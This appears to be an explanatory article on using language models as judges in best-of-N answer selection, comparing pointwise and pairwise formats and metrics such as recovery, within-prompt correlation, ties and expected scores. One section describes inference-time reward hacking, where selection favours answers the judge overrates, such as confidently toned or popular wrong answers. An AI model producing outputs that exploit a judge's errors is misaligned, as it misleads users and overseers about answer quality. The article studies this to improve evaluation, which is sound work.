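# Pointwise and pairwise LLM judging for best-of-N selection under reward-hacking pressure

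## Choosing one answer out of several with a language model as judge

A large language model builds each answer through a series of random draws, so ten requests for the same proof or piece of code usually produce ten different texts, some better than others. In best-of-N selection, a system generates N answers to one prompt, a judge rates them, and the system returns the answer with the highest rating. The judge is often a language model too, sometimes the same one that wrote the answers.

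In pointwise judging, a language model reads one answer at a time and scores each. In pairwise judging, it reads two answers together and either picks the better one or rates both. The two formats lead to different mistakes, and the choice between them affects which answer the user sees.

### Draw, judge, keep

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe best-of-N selection as an algorithm in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. For a fixed number N, the algorithm draws N candidate answers independently from the same model, scores each one, and returns the candidate with the highest score.

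This procedure leaves the model unchanged, which is much of its appeal. Khalaf and colleagues note that best-of-N often matches methods that retrain a model using far more resources. The candidates do not depend on one another, so a system can generate them all at once, and the user waits little longer than for a single answer. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, say that identifying the best candidate is harder than generating the candidates.

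Some answers can be checked automatically, for example by running a program against tests or comparing a sum with a known result. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that such checks need a correct answer or a precise specification, and that many tasks have neither. Another option is voting, which returns the most common answer. Voting needs answers short enough to match one another, and it fails when the most common answer is wrong. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) sampled GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, 128 times on one problem from a 2025 mathematics competition. The model answered correctly 45 times but gave the same wrong number 67 times.

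A judge can in principle find a correct answer that is in the minority, but only if the candidates differ in quality and the judge can detect the difference. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) lists the conditions under which the method helps little: nearly identical candidates, a judge with a weak signal or many tied scores, and applications with no time for more than one attempt.

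### How much there is to gain

On tasks with a right answer, selection can improve on a random pick by at most the difference between pass@N and pass@1. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt, and picking a candidate at random would match it on average. Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of N candidates is correct. A perfect judge would score pass@N, and no method that returns one of the N candidates can do better.

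Strong models still solve many more tasks when given five attempts instead of one. Terminal-Bench 4 has 66 tasks in software engineering, science, security and related fields, and an AI agent has eight hours to complete each one by typing commands into a real computer terminal. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solves 58.2% of the tasks in one attempt and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 solves 57.9%, a difference well inside the margin of error. The difference is larger with five attempts, because Buvanesh and colleagues found that scores rise from pass@1 to pass@5 by 13.0 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points for Fable 5.1.

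Adding those gains to the single-attempt rates gives about 71% for GPT-6 Astra and 79% for Fable 5.1, or 47 and 52 tasks out of 66. The two models look equal on one attempt but would differ by five tasks if each had a perfect judge. Both totals also exceed the best single-attempt result in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, 67.2% by Kimi K3.1 Pro. The comparison is loose because the two sets of runs are not identical, but it suggests that good selection could raise scores as much as using a better model.

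Real judges fall short of this ceiling. Buvanesh and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro choose among eight of its own attempts at each task in an earlier version of Terminal-Bench. As they used more computation for judging, the success rate levelled off about nine points below pass@8. Adding candidates does not close the gap either. When GPT-OSS-20B compared its own solutions to a set of programming problems in pairs, its gap to pass@N grew from roughly 5 points with 8 candidates to roughly 11 with 128. The larger pool contained a correct solution for more of the problems, but the judge more often failed to pick one when it was there.

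### What each call takes in and returns

A pointwise call takes in the user's question and one candidate, and it returns a number. The instruction can be very short:

> Rate the answer below for helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, on a scale of 0 to 100. Reply with one whole number and nothing else.

The question and the candidate follow. This is a condensed version of the prompt Landesberg used. The system calls the judge once for each of the N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. Each call includes only one candidate, so the ranking depends on the judge applying the same standard every time. A system can also score every candidate several times and average the results, which takes proportionally more calls.

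A pairwise call takes in the question and two candidates, and it returns a verdict:

> Below are a question and two answers, A and B. Which answer is better? Reply A, B or TIE, and keep TIE for answers of equal quality. Then state your confidence from 1 to 5.

Guan and Du define the call in the same way, with three possible results: the first candidate, the second, or no preference. They include "no preference" because both candidates may be right, or both wrong, and forcing a choice would then add noise. Language models also tend to favour an answer based on its position in the prompt, so they run the judge on each pair twice, swapping the order the second time.

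With other pairwise prompts, the judge gives numbers. Buvanesh and colleagues show the judge several solutions, tell it to compare and contrast them, and then ask it to rate each from 1 to 10. With two solutions in the prompt, this is still a pairwise comparison, though the output looks like a pair of pointwise scores. The formats differ in whether the judge sees another candidate when it rates.

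A counting problem in Guan and Du illustrates why that could matter. The task is to count the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20, with rotations counted as different arrangements. One candidate solution fixes the 7 in place and gives the number of arrangements around it, eight, as the answer. The other multiplies that eight by the seven possible positions of the 7 and gets 56, which is correct. Guan and Du suggest that a judge could easily overlook the missing step if it read the first solution alone. They gave both solutions to five judges, each checking a different aspect. Four preferred the correct solution, and the fifth, which checked units, had no preference.

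Pairwise judging requires more steps than pointwise judging. Pointwise scores for four candidates already form a ranking. With pairwise judging, four candidates make six possible pairs, and the system needs a rule for choosing one winner from the verdicts.

### Measuring whether the judge chose well

Testing a judge requires a reference label, a measure of quality that does not come from the judge. It may be the result of running tests, a rating by people, or a rating by a stronger model. Landesberg uses stored quality scores between 0 and 1 for chatbot answers, correct-or-incorrect marks for mathematics, and ratings by GPT-5.2 for experiments with weaker judges. He calls the label an "oracle" but warns that the stored scores only approximate true quality.

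Top-1 accuracy is how often the judge's choice is the candidate with the highest reference label. With four candidates, random choice achieves 25%. The measure is easy to read but blind to the size of a mistake, since a near miss counts the same as the worst possible pick. Recovery takes the size into account:

recovery = (Q_judge − Q_random) / (Q_best − Q_random)

Here Q_judge is the average reference label of the candidates the judge picks, Q_random is the average under random choice, and Q_best is the average under perfect choice. Recovery is 0% when the judge does as well as chance, 100% when it always picks the best candidate, and negative when it does worse than chance.

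Landesberg gives an example with one prompt and four candidates, whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Perfect choice yields 0.90. Suppose the judge considers all four excellent and gives them the same score. The system must then pick at random, and the expected quality is the plain average:

(0.90 + 0.70 + 0.69 + 0.68) / 4 = 0.7425, or about 0.74

That is what random choice yields, so the numerator of the formula is zero and so is the recovery. All four answers were fairly good and the judge gave them all good marks, so it was not badly wrong about any of them. But its marks did not help in choosing between them, and the user loses about 0.16 on average compared with the best answer available.

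Suppose instead that the judge could tell the top two candidates from the bottom two but gave equal scores within each group. The expected quality would rise to 0.80. Recovery would be 0.0575 divided by 0.1575, or about 37%, and top-1 accuracy would be 50%. Recovery and top-1 accuracy can also differ widely. If the qualities were 0.90, 0.89, 0.30 and 0.20 and the judge picked the second candidate, top-1 accuracy would be zero but recovery would be about 97%, and a user would hardly notice the mistake.

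When the reference label is either right or wrong, recovery is the share of the gap between the earlier pass@1 and pass@N figures that the judge closes, because random choice gives pass@1 and perfect choice gives pass@N. A judge with 50% recovery would raise Fable 5.1's success rate on Terminal-Bench 4 from 57.9% to about 68%.

Measured recovery can be low even for judges that seem sound. In Landesberg's main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored four candidates for each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Its top-1 accuracy was 31.6% and its recovery was 21.0%. Over the whole dataset, the same scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels. Many teams would consider a judge with that correlation usable, but the figure mostly reflects differences between prompts.

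### Reward hacking without any training

Random gaps in a judge's knowledge would only reduce the possible gain from best-of-N selection. Selection can do more harm than that because it always takes the highest-rated answer, which may be rated highest because it is good or because the judge has overrated it.

Reward hacking occurs when an answer gets a high rating because of the judge's errors rather than the answer's quality. The term is most familiar from training, where a model gradually changes in whatever direction earns more reward and may learn habits that raise its score without helping anyone. In best-of-N selection, the model stays the same, and reward hacking comes from choosing among its answers. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value and so pays too much.

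Suppose the judge scores the four candidates from the earlier example 85, 72, 90 and 70. The third score is too high, perhaps because that answer has a confident tone, while the other three are reasonable. The system returns the third candidate, which has a true quality of 0.69. Random choice would have given 0.74 on average, so recovery is about −33%. A single error made selection worse than random choice because it gave the third candidate the highest score. If the system had drawn only that candidate, the same error would not have changed the result.

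The competition problem with 67 identical wrong answers asks for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfy a set of equations. The correct answer is 1/576. The popular wrong answer, 576, comes from assuming that all three numbers are greater than 1. Buvanesh and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B individually rate one of the wrong solutions twenty times, and it received 10 out of 10 nineteen times. Because 10 is the highest possible score, a correct solution could at best have tied with it under pointwise selection. When the same solution was rated in random groups of four, it received a 1 or a 2 in seventeen of twenty ratings. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, so it does not show how often such reversals occur.

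*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the same problem in models that control robots, where selection increasingly favours actions with over-optimistic scores as N grows.

### Which format picks better

Pairwise judging does not always beat pointwise scoring, even though the competition problem seems to favor it. Some of the clearest evidence on each side comes from the same paper, by Landesberg. On 7,000 pairs of answers judged by GPT-5, pairwise judging raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. Pairwise judging did worse in a smaller trial with four candidates per prompt and a verdict on all six pairs. GPT-5's recovery over 40 prompts was 79.8% with pointwise scores and 68.6% with comparisons. For GPT-4.1-mini, a weaker judge, recovery dropped from 26.2% to 12.3% over 100 prompts.

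Results for models trained specifically to make choices are also split. In *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (2026), the best model that scored options separately reached 62.6% accuracy on one candidate-selection task, against 41.6% for the best model that saw the options together. On a yes-or-no task, seeing the options together gave higher accuracy, at 75.9% against 60.9%.

Whether pointwise or pairwise judging picks the better answer depends on the number of candidates, how similar they are, the strength of the judge and the budget for judging. It also depends on the kind of mistake the judge tends to make, because selection favors candidates that benefit from that mistake.

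## Why scores can track quality overall and still miss the best answer

A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. To check a judge, developers often pool its scores for many answers to many prompts and correlate them with the reference labels. The result is called the global correlation. A judge that chooses badly among answers to the same prompt can still have a high global correlation, because some prompts get better answers than others, and giving those answers higher scores raises the correlation.

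Here is a small invented case, with two prompts and two candidates for each:

| Prompt | Candidate | Reference label | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 0.90 | 80 |
| Easy | B | 0.80 | 90 |
| Hard | C | 0.30 | 20 |
| Hard | D | 0.20 | 30 |

The global correlation is 0.95, but the judge scores the worse candidate higher both times, so its recovery is −100%. Its scores correctly show that the easy prompt got better answers, which doesn't help it choose between A and B.

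### Splitting the agreement in two

Landesberg separates the two kinds of agreement by writing each judge score and each reference label as a prompt average plus the candidate's deviation from that average. The easy prompt has an average score of 85 and an average label of 0.85, so candidate A's score is 85 − 5 and its label is 0.85 + 0.05.

Correlation is a rescaled form of covariance. To compute the covariance, take each candidate's distance from the overall average score, multiply it by the distance from the overall average label, and average the products. Each distance has two parts. For the score, let a be the distance of the prompt's average from the overall average, and let e be the candidate's deviation from the prompt's average. For the label, let b and f be the same two quantities. The product is then

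(a + e)(b + f) = ab + af + eb + ef

Within one prompt, a is the same for every candidate and the deviations f add up to zero, so the term af averages to zero. The term eb disappears for the same reason. This leaves

pooled covariance = average of ab + average of ef

The first term is the between-prompt part and the second is the within-prompt part. In the invented case, the between-prompt part is 30 × 0.30 = 9 and the within-prompt part is −5 × 0.05 = −0.25. The total, 8.75, is strongly positive even though the judge ranks both pairs in the wrong order.

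Only the within-prompt part affects selection. All candidates for a prompt share its average, so raising all their scores by 20 points would not change the winner. The within-prompt correlation is the correlation between the deviations e and f, which is −1 in the invented case.

Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of the scores and labels gives the same split for the correlation:

global correlation = r_between × √(B_judge × B_label) + r_within × √(W_judge × W_label)

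Here r_between is the correlation between the prompt averages, and r_within is the within-prompt correlation. B and W are the shares of the variance between and within prompts, respectively, and they add up to 1.

### How much of the 0.47 helps with choosing

In Landesberg's main experiment, the global correlation was 0.47, but the within-prompt correlation was only 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.30). Recovery was low at 21.0% (interval 18.9% to 23.3%) but clearly above zero, so the judge's scores did contain some information about which candidate was better. On pairs where neither the judge's scores nor the labels were tied, the two agreed 67.6% of the time.

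Most of the variation lay between prompts: 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. That leaves 26% and 19% within prompts. The within-prompt part of the global correlation is therefore

0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) = 0.27 × 0.22 ≈ 0.06

The other 0.41 comes from agreement about prompts, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53 between the prompt averages. So only about an eighth of the figure a developer would normally report relates to choosing an answer. Difficulty is the obvious reason all the answers to one prompt score lower than all the answers to another. Landesberg notes that topic, style and length can have the same effect when they shift the judge's scores and the labels in the same direction.

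The judge also responded weakly to the differences it did detect. A candidate whose label was 0.10 above its prompt's average scored only 1.8 points higher on average on the 100-point scale. The judge used only about 20 distinct scores, so candidates that far apart often tied.

The experiment may have been easier than ordinary best-of-N selection, where every candidate comes from one model with one set of instructions. Here, two of the four candidates came from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, the second serving as a duplicate control. A third came from the same model with different instructions, and the fourth came from the larger Llama 3.1 405B. Only one of the six possible pairs therefore resembles the ordinary case. Because the two answers in that pair tend to be similar in quality, including the duplicate probably raises the number of ties and makes selection harder than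 it would be among four different systems.

### What a within-prompt correlation should be worth

Under idealised conditions, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation. Landesberg uses this result as a baseline. Suppose that the qualities of the N candidates are independent draws from a normal distribution (a bell curve), measured in standard deviations from the average for the prompt. The judge's score for each candidate is

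score = ρ × quality + √(1 − ρ²) × noise

where the noise is an independent draw from the same bell curve. The scores then also follow that bell curve, and their correlation with quality is ρ.

For two normally distributed quantities on this scale, the expected quality of a candidate with score s is ρ × s. A candidate that scores two standard deviations above average is, on average, only 2ρ standard deviations better than average. Selection looks at nothing except the scores, so the same rule holds for the winner:

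expected quality of the winner = ρ × expected highest score

The N scores have the same distribution as the N qualities, so the expected highest score equals the expected highest quality. Call that number M. Random choice yields an expected quality of zero and perfect choice yields M, so

recovery = (ρ × M − 0) / (M − 0) = ρ

M cancels, so the result holds for any number of candidates, but the absolute amounts change with N. M is about 1.03 standard deviations for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. A judge with a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 would gain 0.28 standard deviations over random choice with four candidates and 0.48 with sixteen, while its shortfall from perfect choice would grow from 0.75 to 1.29. So a widening gap to the ceiling, like the one Buvanesh and colleagues found as they added candidates, can appear even when the judge recovers a constant share of the possible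 gain.

For the main experiment, the baseline predicts a recovery of 27%, six points more than the measured 21.0%. Landesberg attributes the difference mainly to ties, which cannot occur in the idealised model because two draws from a continuous bell curve are never exactly equal. Real qualities also may not follow a bell curve, and a judge's errors may be larger at some levels of quality than at others.

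The distribution of quality among the candidates can matter a great deal, because scoring bad candidates low raises the correlation just as scoring good ones high does. Suppose four candidates have labels of 0.90, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.10, and the judge scores them 80, 80, 80 and 20. The within-prompt correlation is 0.99 because the judge scored the one terrible answer far below the rest. But the other three are tied, so the choice among them is random and recovery is only 73%.

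### The same correlation from two very different judges

With the variance shares from the main experiment, the formula for the global correlation becomes

global correlation = 0.774 × r_between + 0.222 × r_within

Two judges can reach 0.47 in different ways. One scores a prompt's candidates higher when their average quality is higher, but orders them at random. The other scores candidates too generously on some prompts and too harshly on others, but ranks the candidates for each prompt well.

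| Judge | Correlation of prompt averages | Within-prompt correlation | Global correlation | Recovery under the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First constructed judge | 0.61 | 0 | 0.47 | 0% |
| Second constructed judge | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 90% |
| Judge in the main experiment | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 27% (measured: 21.0%) |

The first would be worthless for best-of-N selection and the second excellent, but a developer who looked only at the global correlation would consider all three equally good.

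More generally, Landesberg states that any global correlation between 0 and 1 can occur with any level of recovery from 0% to 100%. The proof sketch relies on varying how much of the variance lies between prompts. For a fixed set of prompts and candidates, a high enough global correlation does show that the judge has some ability to order the candidates within a prompt. If 81% of the variance in the labels lies between prompts, a judge without that ability can reach a global correlation of at most √0.81, or 0.90, so a correlation above 0.90 guarantees some ability and one of 0.47 does not.

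### Other judges and other tasks

Landesberg repeated the analysis with five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Global correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

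The global correlation exceeded the within-prompt correlation for every judge. Recovery stayed within about six points of the baseline. Claude Sonnet 4's recovery was above the baseline, so the baseline is not an upper limit.

In the table, the global correlation does rank the five judges in the same order as recovery, whereas the within-prompt correlation reverses Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. When several judges score the same candidates, the better ones may well be better at both global and within-prompt agreement. The global correlation can then be good enough for choosing a judge, though it is a poor guide to how much the chosen judge will gain.

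Mathematics answers can be labelled simply right or wrong. If a share p of the candidates for a problem are right, the variance within that problem is p × (1 − p). This is largest when half are right and zero when all are right or all are wrong, in which case the judge's choice makes no difference. In a set of 512 mathematics problems with 32 candidates each, 70% of the variance in the labels lay within problems, compared with 19% for the chatbot answers. The global correlation was accordingly less misleading, at 0.38 compared with 0.30 within problems, but the judge was hardly better at choosing, and recovery was still only 30%. Because these labels record whether the answer was correct, a language model's preferences among answers cannot explain the weak selection.

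Within-prompt correlation was only a rough guide to recovery on two other public datasets of 300 prompts each. The correlation was 0.63 on RewardBench 2 and 0.62 on HelpSteer2, so the baseline would predict almost the same recovery for both. Actual recovery was 86.7% on RewardBench 2 and 49.5% on HelpSteer2.

The test closest to ordinary use was also the smallest. Llama 3.3 70B wrote four answers to each of 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini judged them, and GPT-5.2 provided the reference labels. The global correlation was high, at 0.70, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 and recovery was 2.2%. The judge picked the best candidate 27.4% of the time, barely more than chance. With so few prompts, luck could easily move these figures by several points, and Landesberg treats them as preliminary. They suggest that selection may be harder when all the candidates come from one model, but they cannot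 show by how much.

A separate test with GPT-5.2's labels gave a similar result for GPT-4.1-nano, a very cheap judge, which had a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 and a recovery of 2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had nearly the same two correlations in the five-judge comparison but recovered 23.8%. A developer needs to measure recovery directly because neither correlation is a substitute for it.

### Where the labels and scores came from

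Landesberg takes the main experiment's reference labels as given from his earlier project. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes what appears to be the same data, with 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and the same five sets of answers, one of them deliberately bad and left out of the main best-of-4 test. The labels come from GPT-5, not from votes by Chatbot Arena's users. GPT-5 read each answer once and scored it from 0 to 100, and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. The PyPI download page for the project's software also names GPT-5 as the source of the labels.

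The 21.0% recovery is therefore a share of the improvement measured by GPT-5's scores, and people might rank the answers differently. The labels also contain random error, because Landesberg and Narayan rated each answer only once, with GPT-5 at a temperature of 1.0, where the same answer can receive a different score each time. These errors differ from candidate to candidate, so they mostly obscure the differences within a prompt and partly cancel in the prompt average. Some of the gap between 0.47 and 0.27 could come from noise in the labels rather than errors by the judge.

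The five-judge comparison limits how much label noise could be lowering the main judge's within-prompt correlation of 0.27. If GPT-5 rated each response many times, its average scores would set a ceiling, because no judge's scores can be expected to correlate better with the noisy labels than those averages do. GPT-5.2 reached 0.70 within prompts, so the ceiling must be at least about 0.70. Correcting for the noise could therefore raise the main judge's correlation to at most 0.27 / 0.70, or about 0.39, assuming that the sample of 500 prompts resembles the full set.

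GPT-5.2's high score of 0.87 may partly reflect errors it shares with GPT-5, which wrote the labels. Both models come from the same developer, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make overlapping mistakes, especially when they are accurate or share a developer or base architecture.

There is also some doubt about which model did the judging. Landesberg names GPT-5 at temperature 0 as the judge in the main experiment, but Landesberg and Narayan report that temperature 0 was not available for GPT-5 and that they used GPT-4.1-nano. If GPT-5 produced both the labels and the scores, a correlation of 0.47 would mean it agreed with itself far less than GPT-5.2 agreed with it. GPT-5 also reached 79.8% recovery with pointwise scores in the 40-prompt trial, nearly four times the main result. The correlations for GPT-4.1-nano in the small test, 0.49 and 0.29, are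 close to the main experiment's 0.47 and 0.27.

One possible explanation is that the main scores actually came from GPT-4.1-nano, though neither paper says so. Differences in prompts, labels or settings might also be responsible. The split into two kinds of agreement is valid whichever model produced the scores, but the 21.0% is weak evidence about GPT-5. If the two sets of verdicts came from different models, part of the large gain from pairwise judging on 7,000 pairs could also reflect the change of judge.

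All the replications are also by Landesberg, so they broaden the evidence but are not an independent check. The mathematics result is the most useful because it does not depend on the disputed labels.

### Why averaging helps compare models but not answers

A judge that is poor at picking the best answer to a prompt can still be good at comparing two models. Suppose model A's answers are better than model B's by 0.02 on every prompt, and the judge's score for each answer has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.15. On one prompt, the error in the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 × √2, or about 0.21. This is about ten times the real difference, so the judge prefers the better answer only about 54% of the time.

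When scores are averaged over many prompts, the error in the average difference shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts. With 500 prompts, the error is about 0.0095, and the judge would put model A ahead about 98% of the time. With 5,000 prompts, it is about 0.003, and a mistake would be extremely unlikely. Differences in prompt difficulty also cancel, because both models answer the same prompts.

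Actual scores show the same effect. Landesberg and Narayan compared five systems by their average scores from GPT-4.1-nano, using samples of 500 to 5,000 prompts. Even without correction, the averages put 90.9% of the pairs of systems in the right order. Easy pairs raised this figure, because one system was instructed to confuse and mislead users, and it appears in four of the ten pairs. If the judge got all four right, it was right on about 85% of the other six. One of those six compared a model with a copy of itself, so there was almost no real difference between the two.

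Averaging over many prompts reduces errors that vary from prompt to prompt, but not an error that always favours the same model. Landesberg and Narayan adjusted the judge's scores to match the labels for one ordinary system, then applied the same adjustment to the others. For the deliberately unhelpful system, the adjusted scores were still 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, and more prompts would not have reduced the error. That system stayed in last place only because its answers were so much worse than the rest.

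Best-of-N selection makes a separate choice for every prompt, so a good choice on one prompt does not help a user who submitted a different one. Averaging repeated ratings of the same candidate reduces only the part of the error that changes between ratings. If the judge misreads an answer in the same way each time, the average will contain the same mistake.

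## Tied and saturated scores, and how far they can be repaired

A judge can also choose poorly because it gives several candidates the same score. The judge in Landesberg's main experiment used only about 20 distinct scores and tied 67% of candidate pairs. The reference labels tied only 16% of pairs, so at least three-quarters of the judge's ties were between candidates that differed in measured quality.

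Ties at the top matter most, because the system returns only one answer. For about 99% of prompts, at least two candidates shared the highest score, and the system picked among them at random. Counting unresolved ties as coin tosses lowers the judge's agreement with the labels from 67.6% to 55.2%.

### From 101 possible scores to a handful

A language model writes a score one token at a time, where a token is a word, word fragment or digit. It computes a probability for each possible next token, and a judge at temperature 0 returns the most likely one. Some numbers tend to be likely whatever the quality of the answer. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, note that on fine scales models often choose multiples of 5 or 10. They suspect that this comes from biases learned in training, since round numbers are so common in text. In one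 large training collection, "25 percent" appears about 5 million times, against about 1 million for "24 percent" or "26 percent". There are 21 multiples of 5 from 0 to 100, so this tendency would explain why Landesberg's judge used about 20 values.

The scores for any one prompt must cluster on far fewer than 20 values to produce so many ties. If a judge used all 20 values equally often and scored each candidate independently, only 5% of pairs would tie, and one of the four candidates would have the highest score outright in 90% of prompts.

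Suppose the judge gives 85 to four answers in five and 75 to the rest. Two answers then tie with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, close to the measured rate. A single winner requires one score of 85 and three of 75, which has a probability of

4 × 0.8 × 0.2³ ≈ 0.026

If the less common score were 95 instead of 75, the tie rate would still be 68%, but 41% of prompts would have a single winner. Landesberg's figure of 1% fits a score of 75 much better, which suggests that the judge gives most candidates the same high score and marks down only the occasional weak one. This is saturation, where scores cluster at the top of the range the judge actually uses and leave no room to score the best answer higher.

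### Ties and ceilings elsewhere

Ties were common with Landesberg's other judges too. Of the five judges compared, GPT-5.2 tied on 24.8% of pairs and the other four tied on 55% to 61%. But the tie rate does not determine recovery. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B tied at almost the same rate (59.7% and 60.7%), yet Claude's recovery was more than twice Llama's. On the pairs they did not tie, Claude agreed with the labels 77.7% of the time and Llama 60.4%.

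Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, found ties on agent tasks, where answers are long records of commands and their results. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs of attempts at Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, one successful and one failed. The model, used as a standard judge, gave both attempts the same score 27% of the time. These ties occurred even though the prompt showed both attempts together, which makes this pairwise judging with numerical ratings.

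Saturation depends on the judge as well as the task. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026), four open models rated solutions to research-level mathematics problems on a scale of 1 to 10. OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models used most of the scale. Scores from Alibaba's two Qwen3 models clustered near 10, especially those from the larger model, even though more than half of the model-written solutions were wrong. Each Qwen3 model scored 53% of the wrong solutions above the problem's average.

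### Why recalibration leaves the choice unchanged

Developers often try to improve a judge's scores by recalibrating them against reference labels. If answers that score 85 have an average label of 0.70, for instance, the developer replaces 85 with 0.70. The recalibration is monotone if it never reverses the order of two scores. Landesberg proves that a strictly increasing recalibration cannot change which candidates score highest.

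Let f be the recalibration, with f(a) > f(b) whenever a > b, and let m be the highest score among the candidates. Every candidate that scored m now scores f(m), and every candidate with a lower score s now scores f(s), which is below f(m). The same candidates therefore share first place before and after recalibration, and a random choice among them has the same expected quality. This also holds if the developer uses a different f for each prompt, as long as all candidates for a given prompt go through the same one.

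Isotonic regression, a standard recalibration method, fits a curve that never falls but may have flat stretches. It might map both 85 and 90 to 0.80, so a candidate that had won outright with 90 would now tie with any that scored 85. The method can therefore add ties, but it can't break them or move a lower-scoring candidate ahead of a higher-scoring one.

Landesberg applied isotonic regression to the scores of all five judges. The global correlation rose by about 23% on average, while recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points. Correlation can rise even when the scores stay in the same order, because it measures how well the points fit a straight line, and recalibration can straighten a curved relationship.

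A recalibration that also uses answer length can reorder candidates. It raised recovery by 2.6 points on average but lowered agreement on untied pairs by 3.7 points. Both results would make sense if length broke many ties slightly better than chance but was less reliable than the judge's own scores. Such a recalibration would also favor longer or shorter answers for reasons unrelated to quality.

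### Averaging over the scores the judge might have given

Taking only the most likely score discards the other probabilities, which may differ between two tied answers. The expected score keeps them by weighting each allowed score s by its probability p(s):

expected score = Σ p(s) × s / Σ p(s)

The denominator corrects for any probability that the model assigns to tokens outside the scale. Here are two answers whose most likely score is 8:

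| Score | Probability for answer A | Probability for answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Expected score | 8.4 | 7.6 |

An ordinary judge would give both responses an 8, but the expected score ranks A higher. Calculating it takes no extra calls because the model already computes the score probabilities.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two kinds of score with four judges on two datasets of answer pairs, RewardBench and MT-Bench. They used a scale from 1 to 9 and gave half credit for ties, the average result of a coin toss. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. The figures for pointwise judging without written reasoning were:

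| Judge and dataset | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench | 71.9% | 81.5% |

Nearly all of the gain on RewardBench came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the expected score was higher for the better answer in 72% of those ties. That is 22 points better than a coin toss, which adds about 3.7 points (0.17 × 22) to the overall accuracy, out of a measured gain of 4.0. By the same calculation, breaking ties accounts for 6.7 of Llama's 7.1 points.

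Expected scores work less well if the judge writes out its reasoning first, because the score that follows from its argument becomes much more likely than the others. For GPT-4o's pointwise scores on RewardBench, reasoning reduced the standard deviation of the score probabilities from 0.103 to 0.039 of the scale. Llama's accuracy with expected scores was 72.7% with reasoning and 79.3% without it. In a test on 300 prompts, Landesberg also found that reasoning lowered accuracy from 39% to 35% and used about 45 times as many tokens.

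Kwok and colleagues used expected scores to remove every tie on Terminal-Bench 2. In one example, two agents had to speed up a database query without changing its output. One waited five minutes for the original query to finish and checked that its own results matched. The other tested its query against a modified copy of the database, and its solution failed. A standard judge with a 1–5 scale tied the two in 88 of 100 trials and ranked the correct solution higher in the other 12. Expected scores on the same scale ranked the correct solution higher in 69 trials and the wrong one higher in 31. With 20 score levels, the split was 77 to 23.

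Breaking the 88 ties at random would give about 56 correct choices in 100 trials, so it is fairer to compare 77 with 56 than with 12.

This adjustment removes the gain in another of their tests. OpenAI does not expose GPT-5.5's token probabilities, so Kwok and colleagues passed the model's written analysis to Gemini 2.5 Flash and computed expected scores from Gemini's probabilities. Accuracy rose from 74.9% to 80.1%, and the tie rate fell from 10.9% to zero. But they counted a judgment as correct only if the successful attempt scored strictly higher, so ties counted as mistakes. Breaking GPT-5.5's ties at random would have given about 80.4%. With 16 evaluations per pair, random tie-breaking would have given 81.6%, compared with 81.2% for expected scores.

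Providers that return token probabilities may not return all the ones a judge needs. OpenAI's interface for GPT-4o returned only the 20 most likely tokens, and Licht and colleagues found that this list typically lacked at least one of the nine allowed scores for more than 90% of texts. Some models also split two-digit numbers into two tokens, so Licht and colleagues used the digits 1 to 9, and Kwok and colleagues replaced numbers with letters.

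### Scoring the same answer several times

A system without access to probabilities can approximate the expected score by sampling several scores and averaging them. If an answer has a 60% chance of scoring 8 and a 40% chance of scoring 9, the average approaches 8.4 as the number of samples grows.

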